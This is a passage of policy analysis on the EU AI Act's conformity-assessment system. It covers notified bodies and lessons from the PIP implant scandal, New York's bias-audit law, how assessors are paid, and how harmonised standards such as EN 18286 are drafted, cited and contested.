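Member states have had the legal basis to designate notified bodies since 2 August 2025, though Zenner notes that the Act gives them no specific deadline for finishing. For medical devices, the wait may be longer. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, commented on the 2026 deal in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*. It expected that designation procedures might begin only in early 2027, because the EU and the member states first had to adopt implementing acts. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies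 and then assess the devices. The association had already warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

The shortage is real, though Team-NB's members have a reason to stress it because they would benefit from an easier route to designation. It is more urgent for biometrics, where the rules start in December 2027. If the technical standards are still incomplete by then, a private company with a new face-recognition product will need a certificate that nobody is yet entitled to issue.

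### Breast implants and the limits of an audit

The best-known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its technical file. Surgeons put them into an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide. The implants carried a CE marking, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality management system.

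TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and the company knew the inspectors were coming. Staff hid the industrial silicone and showed them the proper paperwork. The inspectors did not examine the implants or the purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel. The French authorities discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010.

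Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the device law of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also accepted that the procedure exists to protect patients, but left it to national law whether they can claim damages from a negligent body. Schmitt lost her case in Germany. French appeal courts found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

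*Schmitt* interprets a 1993 directive and doesn't bind courts on the AI Act, though they may reason in the same way. The AI Act is stricter in one respect, since an assessor that finds the provider's tests inadequate must run its own. But it is weaker than current device law in that Annex VII of the Act lacks two rules the EU adopted for devices after the scandal. Those rules require notified bodies to audit device makers at least once a year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

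An AI provider could repeat PIP's trick with less effort by submitting one version of a model for assessment and supplying another to customers. Announced visits to the provider's offices would probably not reveal this. An assessor would have to obtain a copy from a customer, or query the live system, and compare it with the certified version.

*Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement by the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, criticised a planned reform of medical device law that would largely abolish unannounced audits. In December, the association warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members, including TÜV Rheinland, earn money from such checks, but unannounced visits directly address what went wrong at PIP.

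### The price of stricter assessors

Governments responded to PIP by scrutinising the notified bodies more closely, and many of the weaker ones closed or stopped assessing medical devices. Europe had about eighty notified bodies before the scandal, but only about twenty were designated under the new Medical Devices Regulation when it began to apply in May 2021. Meanwhile, manufacturers had to obtain new certificates even for products that had been on sale for years.

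This created a backlog of applications. In its January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines, the Commission reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and that notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, by which time almost 23,000 old certificates would have expired. In surveys the Commission published, most notified bodies said that a certificate took thirteen to eighteen months. To avoid possible shortages of devices, the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class.

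The number of notified bodies has since grown to around fifty, so the shortage was partly a problem of timing. But during the delay, patients continued to receive devices approved under the rules that had failed to stop PIP. A lack of assessors was also among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules for AI. Lenient outside assessment could repeat the failures at PIP, but strict requirements don't protect anyone while their start date keeps being postponed.

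AI may be harder for notified bodies to assess than medical devices, because they need people who understand both machine learning and the product. A specialist in heart monitors can't necessarily judge a neural network, and AI companies compete to hire those who can.

### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of AI tools that employers use to select candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and can be higher for later ones.

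The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and compares each group's rate with that of the group selected most often. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool that did badly. The auditor also doesn't look at the quality management system or the technical file, which a notified body would examine.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its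 website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below that level suggests possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results might also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to it. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

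For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed sixteen experts and practitioners involved in the scheme. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The interviews help explain why a duty to hire an auditor produced so few audits, though sixteen are too few to establish how common each problem was.

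The city's enforcement was also weak. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) examined the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints in that time. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Operators on the city's information line misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

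Annex VII avoids some of these faults. A notified body has a legal right to the data and can refuse the certificate a provider needs to sell the product. But the AI Act also lets companies decide first whether they are exempt under Article 6(3), and relies on authorities to catch those that get it wrong. None of the New York studies measured whether audited tools treated applicants more fairly than unaudited ones, so they are evidence about compliance, not about the benefits of audits.

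### Who pays the assessor

A provider chooses its notified body, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement in particular. An assessor known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient competitor, and one that withdraws a certificate also loses the income from the surveillance audits.

The ban on consultancy addresses only part of the problem, and its boundaries are uncertain. DEKRA tells manufacturers that they can "rely on us to navigate the most demanding regulatory requirements". BSI promotes a separate service that tests algorithms and datasets. Nothing indicates that BSI would sell this service to a company and then assess the same product, but a body that did so would be examining a file containing its own results. Article 31 also sets no limit on how long a body may serve one client or how much of its income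 may come from that client.

There is good experimental evidence, though from pollution control, that how auditors are paid matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

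The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

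A smokestack reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a dataset is "sufficiently representative", so the effect on AI assessments might be smaller. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

The AI Act already includes a version of assessor assignment for biometric systems within the AI Office's remit. The provider still pays the notified body, but the Commission chooses the body and can withdraw the work immediately if it is done badly. Extending this to every compulsory assessment would require a public office to manage the assignments, and some providers would get an assessor who knew their field less well than the one they would have chosen. The office would also have little choice while there are so few assessors.

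Fixed fees from a common fund would stop assessors from competing on price. But someone would have to set the fee, and one that covers a thorough assessment of face-recognition software might be too high for a small company with a simple product. Public assessors would remove the commercial motive altogether, but taxpayers would have to fund them, and governments would have to recruit the same scarce specialists on public salaries.

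Greater liability to victims would give assessors a financial reason to be careful. Article 31 requires them to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the risk, but after *Schmitt* a victim's chances of compensation depend on where they sue. A uniform EU rule would fix that, though higher premiums would raise fees and might keep some companies out of the market.

Repeat testing would probably be the cheapest first step. An authority could pick a small share of certified systems at random, obtain them from customers and have a different body test them. The authority would need to pay for the second test and protect the provider's secrets, but providers could still choose their assessor, and every assessor would know that another body might check its work.

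## How a standard acquires legal force

Notified bodies and self-assessing providers need harmonised standards to turn the AI Act's general requirements into something they can check. Private organisations write these standards, which have no legal effect under the Act until the Commission publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation.

Only one standard, EN 18286:2026, has been cited under the AI Act. It describes the quality management system a provider should have, and was cited almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

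### The Commission's request

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write European AI standards. A European standard can become a harmonised standard only if the Commission has formally asked for it, in a decision called a standardisation request. The associations may refuse a request.

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, and by then legislators had adopted a final text that the request did not reflect. The Commission therefore replaced the request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) keeps the same ten subjects, including risk management, datasets, human oversight, accuracy and quality management, but ties them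 to the articles of the final Act. Where applicable, the standards must contain test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". Each standard must also specify how far it covers each legal requirement. Drafters may build on international standards only if these are compatible with the Act's definitions and aims.

The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. That was never realistic. Even EN 18286, the furthest along of the standards written specifically for the Act, did not reach public consultation until two months after the deadline. The request expires on 28 February 2027. If the remaining standards aren't finished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue another.

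### Drafting and the review of February 2025

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, and adopting it would have saved time. But the European Commission concluded that it did not fit Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who was investigating a complaint about how the standards bodies work, that the standard has a different concept of risk and that its management system has a different objective. According to Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a webinar for BSI, ISO/IEC 42001 addresses whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, whereas EN 18286 addresses whether the organisation's procedures ensure that each AI system complies with the Act.

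ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company select from a list of controls. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post about the draft, adamleonsmith says a harmonised standard can't leave that much to the provider. According to the post, the Commission first signalled in May 2024 that the international standard would not be sufficient, and a project for a new European one was approved in October 2024. By then, seventeen months of the original 23-month timetable had passed.

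Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't vote or draft.

In February 2025 the Commission went further and reviewed all the drafts at once. About a dozen officials from its digital department and its Joint Research Centre took part. They used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the outside consultants who often assess standards. According to the European Commission, its criteria include the following:

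- The requirements are consistent with EU law, and do not interpret it or repeat it unsuitably.
- The wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and can show compliance objectively.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the company or its competence and resources.

The main faults concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not say which drafts had these faults, or whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed. Vagueness seems more likely, given a checklist that rules out arbitrary choices.

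The consultation draft of EN 18286 illustrates the problem of fit between standards. It referred readers to an annex of the risk-management standard for more on fundamental rights, but that standard was still a working draft. The draft of EN 18286 had no normative references, which are other documents a user must follow to comply. This probably helped it advance faster than the other standards.

The last criterion on the checklist suits products such as lifts better than quality management systems. Article 17 requires providers to manage resources and assign responsibilities to staff. The draft had clauses on resources and competence, so a literal reading of the checklist would have disqualified it. The Commission planned to use the same checklist for its final review, so it presumably applied this criterion loosely.

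### Public enquiry and approval

The public enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025. National standards bodies had until 22 January 2026 to gather comments in their countries and vote. Seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, could comment but not vote.

After an enquiry, the committee normally revises the text and sends a final draft to a second ballot, the formal vote. Technical comments made at that stage have to wait for the next revision. But the committee can sometimes skip the formal vote, so CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* advises members to vote yes at the enquiry only if they could accept the draft even if none of their technical comments were adopted.

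CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two bodies' technical boards adopted two weeks before the enquiry opened, to get the main AI standards out by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If an enquiry was positive and JTC 21 skipped the formal vote, the committee would deal with the comments only in the next version of the standard. This saves months, but a standard could acquire legal force with faults that reviewers had already reported.

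EN 18286 seems to have gone to a formal vote instead of taking this shortcut, though no announcement confirms this. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard, records the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" as completed on 11 June 2026. The BSI slides by Naderi and colleagues attribute one note to the "FprEN", CEN's label for a final draft that goes to formal vote.

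The slides also refer to clauses 8.8, 8.9 and 9.7, but chapters 8 and 9 of the enquiry draft ended at 8.7 and 9.6. The text evidently changed after the enquiry. Under the October measures, skipping the vote would have meant leaving the comments for later, so JTC 21 very probably revised the draft and put it to a formal vote.

The remaining dates do not show whether a vote was held or skipped. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) places the approval in June and does not mention a ballot. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 12 July as the date of adoption. Under CEN procedure, the final steps follow one month after either a positive vote or a decision to skip the vote. Publication was then due on 4 August, about six months earlier than the catalogue had listed when the enquiry opened.

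### Citation and the *James Elliott* ruling

Approval made EN 18286 a European standard that anyone could buy and use, but gave it no effect under the AI Act. The Commission first had to check the text against the Act and its own request. It then cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert records the legal effect as starting on 14 October 2026, three months after adoption.

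The Commission now takes this check more seriously, partly because of a dispute over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction had used stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard for such stone, given that a private body had written it, and if so, how.

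In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards at the request of national courts. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, because the standard has legal effects and the Commission controls how it is made. The Commission requests the standard, must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and must check the final draft before publication. A national court that is unsure what a clause of EN 18286 means can therefore ask the Court of Justice.

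After the ruling, the Commission revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and moved citations from the information series of the Official Journal to the legislative series. It also became more involved in drafting, as its presence in JTC 21 shows. These changes make a successful court challenge less likely, but they take time.

The ruling also left a tension over the European Commission's role that matters more for AI than for gravel. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted responsibility for checking that standards match the law, but said it had no power to interfere with their technical content. Legal and technical questions are hard to separate in a standard on bias. The choice of which error rates to compare between groups of borrowers is technical, but it also helps determine how far the standard protects them from discrimination.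 If the Commission objects to that choice, its main option is to refuse to cite the standard, after years of work and with providers waiting.

### Annex ZA

A cited standard gives its users a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only within the limits set out in Annex ZA, a table at the back of the standard that links its clauses to provisions of the Act. A lawyer should look at this annex first, even though drafters label it "informative", which in a standard means that it contains no requirements of its own.

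One row can be worked out from the contents page of the enquiry draft. The clause numbers may have changed in the final version.

| Provision of the AI Act | Clause of the standard | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(i) | 9.5 | Procedures for reporting serious incidents |

Suppose an inspector visits a company that sells credit-scoring models. Article 17(1)(i) requires the company to have procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. If the company shows that its procedures satisfy clause 9.5, the inspector must start from the assumption that they also satisfy Article 17(1)(i).

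The row covers nothing else. The separate duty to report an actual incident on time is in Article 73, and the accuracy of the credit model falls under Article 15. A company with excellent procedures that waited six months to report an incident would have broken Article 73, and complying with clause 9.5 would be no defence.

It is unclear whether the presumption covers Article 17. The preamble to the European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption under Article 40 as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A court that read this wording strictly could treat compliance with EN 18286 as good evidence that a provider meets Article 17, but not as creating a legal presumption. In a newsletter written before adoption, adamleonsmith predicted that the standard would "hopefully" confer one.

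The Commission evidently believes that the standard has this effect, since it requested a standard on Article 17 and then cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* also presents the standard as a way to demonstrate conformity with that article. National authorities will probably accept this view in practice.

### Relying on a standard, or ignoring it

Normally a provider must demonstrate that it complies. If it has followed a cited standard, it is presumed to conform and public authorities must prove otherwise, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards.

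An authority can challenge the presumption of conformity in more than one way. It may find that the company did not follow the standard in practice, for example because nobody had trained staff to use the written incident procedure. In that case the presumption never arose. Or the company may have followed every clause and still broken the law because the standard itself was inadequate. The authority then needs evidence about the particular system, such as results from its own tests. The presumption does not prevent the authority from demanding the technical documentation or investigating as usual.

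The presumption may also help little in a private lawsuit. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice held that the presumption attached to the standard for stone did not bind a national court deciding whether the goods were of merchantable quality under a contract. A bank that buys a faulty scoring model could probably argue the same against a supplier that had followed every AI standard.

Providers do not have to follow harmonised standards. A company may design its own quality management system, but it must then document how it meets the legal requirements and persuade any inspector who asks. This may be only a minor inconvenience for a large company with a mature system, but a small company would need to pay for legal and technical advice that the standard would largely have replaced.

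A company that sells face recognition may feel that it has little choice, since it would otherwise lose the option of assessing itself.

### Formal objections

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can challenge the citation of a harmonised standard if it considers that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Companies, charities and people harmed by an AI system cannot start this procedure, though they can try to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

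Under the AI Act, the Commission must apply the objection procedure to a standard if a national authority acts against a system and the Commission agrees that flaws in the standard caused the problem. A bad test for bias, discovered through a single credit model, could therefore lose its legal effect for every provider.

This safeguard works slowly, though. Until the Commission restricts or withdraws the citation, other providers can continue to rely on the standard, and the authorities must disprove conformity in each case. Member states therefore do better to find faults during drafting. The Commission has repeatedly encouraged national authorities to take part in JTC 21, and in its 2025 request it gave avoiding later objections as a reason.

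### Why the Commission did not write the rules itself

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that fail to comply with the request or to address fundamental rights adequately. The Commission may do so only if no cited standard covers the requirement and none is likely to within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

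CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline twice, so the European Commission had a good case for using its power to adopt common specifications. But it told the Ombudsman, whose inquiry began in September 2025, that it was not planning to. It valued standardisation as a way to capture the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society, and preferred to help JTC 21 finish. It was considering other measures, such as guidance, to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the standards arrived and proved inadequate.

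The Commission's choice not to write common specifications while the standards were being drafted was defensible. Most experts who understand how to test a neural network are already busy in JTC 21 or in companies, and a parallel text would have competed for their time. It might also have encouraged opponents of a strict standard to stop negotiating and lobby the Commission instead. Companies would have had to adapt twice, because the Commission must withdraw common specifications once it cites a standard on the same subject.

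Guidance is a weak substitute because it does not create a presumption of conformity or allow a biometric provider to avoid a notified body. The Commission's timing is also questionable. If it waits until standards are finished before rejecting them, it will have little time to write its own rules before the high-risk obligations begin. A short common specification on one urgent subject, such as accuracy testing for face recognition, would have been a useful fallback, and JTC 21 could have used it as a starting point.

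### Why drafting ran late

The timetable caused some of the delay. The Commission made its first request more than a year before the Act was final, which was sensible if the standards were to be ready on time, but the drafters were working towards a text that kept changing. In its 2025 request, the Commission also described the subjects as "technically complex and novel". A committee writing a standard for lifts can draw on decades of accidents and test results, but JTC 21 had to turn the protection of fundamental rights into requirements that an engineer can check, with no established method for doing so.

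The Commission's own demands also took time. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, so drafters had to start a new standard, and its review in February 2025, only two months before the original deadline, found problems across the set of standards. Both decisions were probably right. A standard that let each provider pick its own controls would have been quicker to finish, but inspectors could not have used it to tell whether a company complied. The delay did more damage because the original schedule left little room for it.

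Reaching consensus is also slow. JTC 21 has an unusually large number of participants for European AI standardisation, according to CEN-CENELEC. They include companies, academics and campaign groups, whose disagreements over bias or human oversight are partly political. Legislators passed these disagreements on to the committee by leaving the essential requirements so general.

EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. The enquiry lasted twelve weeks, and the approval stage closed twenty weeks later, in June. Adoption took another month and citation three more. At the same pace, a standard would have to enter its enquiry by about mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems begin. Skipping the formal vote could shorten this by a few months, as could a faster review by the Commission. But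 EN 18286 may have been one of the easier cases, because companies have used quality management systems for decades. A standard for measuring bias may attract more comments and take longer to check.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, which usually takes more than a year for a law of this kind, so it is unlikely to apply in time for the first AI standards. Until then, Regulation 1025/2012 continues to govern requests, citations and objections.

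## Who writes the standards and who may read them

JTC 21 has more than 200 registered experts. They join through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, which usually charges a membership fee. Most experts pay their own travel costs, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying.

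Five working groups draft the standards. Their members speak for themselves and their employers, and the groups work by consensus. Only the national delegations vote on the drafts, and each presents a position agreed by a "mirror committee" in its country.

A company therefore has no vote of its own, but one with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts from one company had defended each other's comments while representing different countries. A small German firm can probably spare at most one person for DIN.

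### Groups without a vote

EU law gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to representation in standardisation. One organisation represents each interest. These organisations receive EU grants and can take part in drafting, but they can't vote. The European Commission described their roles in JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman and gave their average annual funding for all standardisation work, not only AI.

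| Organisation | Interest | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but takes little part in technical discussions |
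| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins several working groups |

These groups have considerable influence even though they cannot vote. SBS leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC credits ANEC's experts with contributing to it from the beginning. Other participants include Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights.

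Taking part is still hard for them. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. Much of the relevant drafting also happens in the international bodies ISO and IEC, which do not automatically admit the four organisations. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones.

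### Two counts of the membership

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others described as members in posts or conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

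The list is incomplete, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm that everyone on it was a member. A LinkedIn search may well overrepresent consultants because, unlike most civil servants, they have a commercial reason to advertise such work, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

The committee's own figures suggest the opposite. In March 2025, its inclusiveness task group sent out a questionnaire about nationality, gender and the interests people represented. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission's account does not give the number of replies or the share of each group. If corporate experts were less likely than others to reply, the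 results understate industry's share.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the questionnaire treated them as independents, the comparable industry share in Corporate Europe Observatory's list would be the 54 corporate employees, or 38%, and both sources could be describing much the same committee. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry because they don't have to declare who is paying them, and its sources suggested that large companies hire them to speak in countries where the companies have no office. Requiring consultants to name their clients would do more to resolve the dispute than counting the members again.

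The Commission has also changed its account. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later it cited the questionnaire instead. It also told the Ombudsman that the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, so its earlier statement cannot have come from an official count of employers.

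### Influence beyond the headcount

Since national delegations vote, the national mirror committees matter at least as much as JTC 21's membership. A few national bodies publish their membership lists, which are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats in the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation must present the agreed national position, but usually has the time to help shape it.

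Whoever supplies the first draft has an advantage too. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that a working group often begins with an empty page, and companies offer their internal policies as a starting point. ECOS (2025) wants such preparatory drafts to follow the same rules on inclusiveness and transparency as later ones, and wants a group to adopt one as its working draft only if everyone involved agrees. Requiring unanimity would protect the weaker participants, but it would also let any company veto the starting text, and the committee is already very late.

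Large companies do not always get the standards they want. According to an anonymous expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality management standard. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, which the expert said would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The companies lost after a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year.

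### Standards and fundamental rights

Critics' main objection to this arrangement is that an elected legislature or a court should decide questions about equality. The objection would stand even if JTC 21 were perfectly balanced. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two French academics whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after a provider's precautions be "acceptable". If a credit-scoring model wrongly rejects more women than men, someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and critics see that as a question about equality.

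Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. The standard will help determine how providers test for bias and what counts as fair under Article 10. If it moves as fast as EN 18286 did, the Commission could cite it about two months before the rules for credit scoring begin to apply.

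Product standards have always involved some value judgements, since a limit on lead in toys reflects a view about how much risk is tolerable. But making a toy safer for one child doesn't usually make it more dangerous for another, whereas a lender that changes its model to reject fewer applicants from one group may reject more from another, or lose money. The people most affected by these trade-offs rarely help write the standards.

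A committee can also avoid the question by prescribing steps instead of results. A standard might require a provider to examine its data, record any bias and take measures against it, without limiting how much bias may remain, which leaves the provider to set its own limit. Shrishak points out that a company could complete every step and the harm might remain. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, acknowledged that a focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

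Parliament and the Council did not decide how much bias is too much, which weakens the defence that the legislature has already made the political decisions in the Act's essential requirements. Commission review is a more substantial safeguard. The Commission has relied on the consultancy EY to assess draft standards for other laws, but EY has people in JTC 21, and the Commission is using its own staff for the AI standards. Those staff can reject a vague draft, but they have less basis for rejecting one that is clear and lenient.

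The Commission also argues, correctly, that only people with technical and industrial experience can turn legal requirements into specifications. Human-rights lawyers working alone would probably write tests that nobody could carry out. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, accepts that delegation to experts has respectable precedents, such as central banking. But central banks don't usually let commercial banks vote on interest rates. The need for engineers also doesn't justify concealing who employs them.

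The best argument for the committee is that without a bias standard, each provider of a credit model would decide in private what bias is acceptable, which may be worse. JTC 21 at least has to submit its draft for public comment. Its standard will also create only a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so a rejected borrower can still sue under discrimination law.

BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes keeping definitions of ethical values and fundamental rights out of standards. It also proposes that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check that new product laws do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Keeping such definitions entirely out of a standard on bias would be hard, but legislators could set limits for a few sensitive uses, such as lending and police face recognition, and leave the test methods to the standards committee. They would then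 have to agree on those limits, which they avoided doing when they passed the Act.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission replied in August that its digital department did not hold them. Corporate Europe Observatory had already complained on 16 July to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

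The Ombudsman opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman asked the Commission thirteen questions and said the committee's task involved "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In January 2025, the Commission had stated that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the standards bodies produce them. The Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with recent case law, including *James Elliott*, which requires the Commission to monitor the drafting in detail.

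In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that duty but rejected most of the proposed remedies. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude all companies that provide AI systems, and their expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but a public register of employers would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

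The Ombudsman was largely satisfied with monitoring but not with openness. A letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But the Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

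The decision clears the Commission's conduct but does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private, and its suggestions to the Commission are not binding. The Commission will have an opportunity to act on them when its current standardisation request expires in February 2027. That request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve small firms and civil society. In a new request, the Commission could also ask them to publish each expert's employer, though they would be free to refuse the request.

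### Free access to finished standards

National standards bodies sell standards at prices they set themselves, and the income helps fund their work. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The General Court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned it on 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). The Court reasoned that these standards form part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires. It held that this public interest overrides the commercial one.

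The Commission accepts that it must disclose any standard that forms part of EU law, as EN 18286 has since its citation in October 2026. A small company, or a rejected job applicant who wants to know what an employer's software supplier should have done, can therefore request it from the Commission under the EU's access-to-documents law without paying the sale price. The Commission normally has fifteen working days to reply. Access does not include a right to republish the standard, and CEN and CENELEC still apply their copyright policy to copying and distribution, subject to the ruling. Many companies will probably keep buying copies because they want the text at once and a licence to share it among staff.

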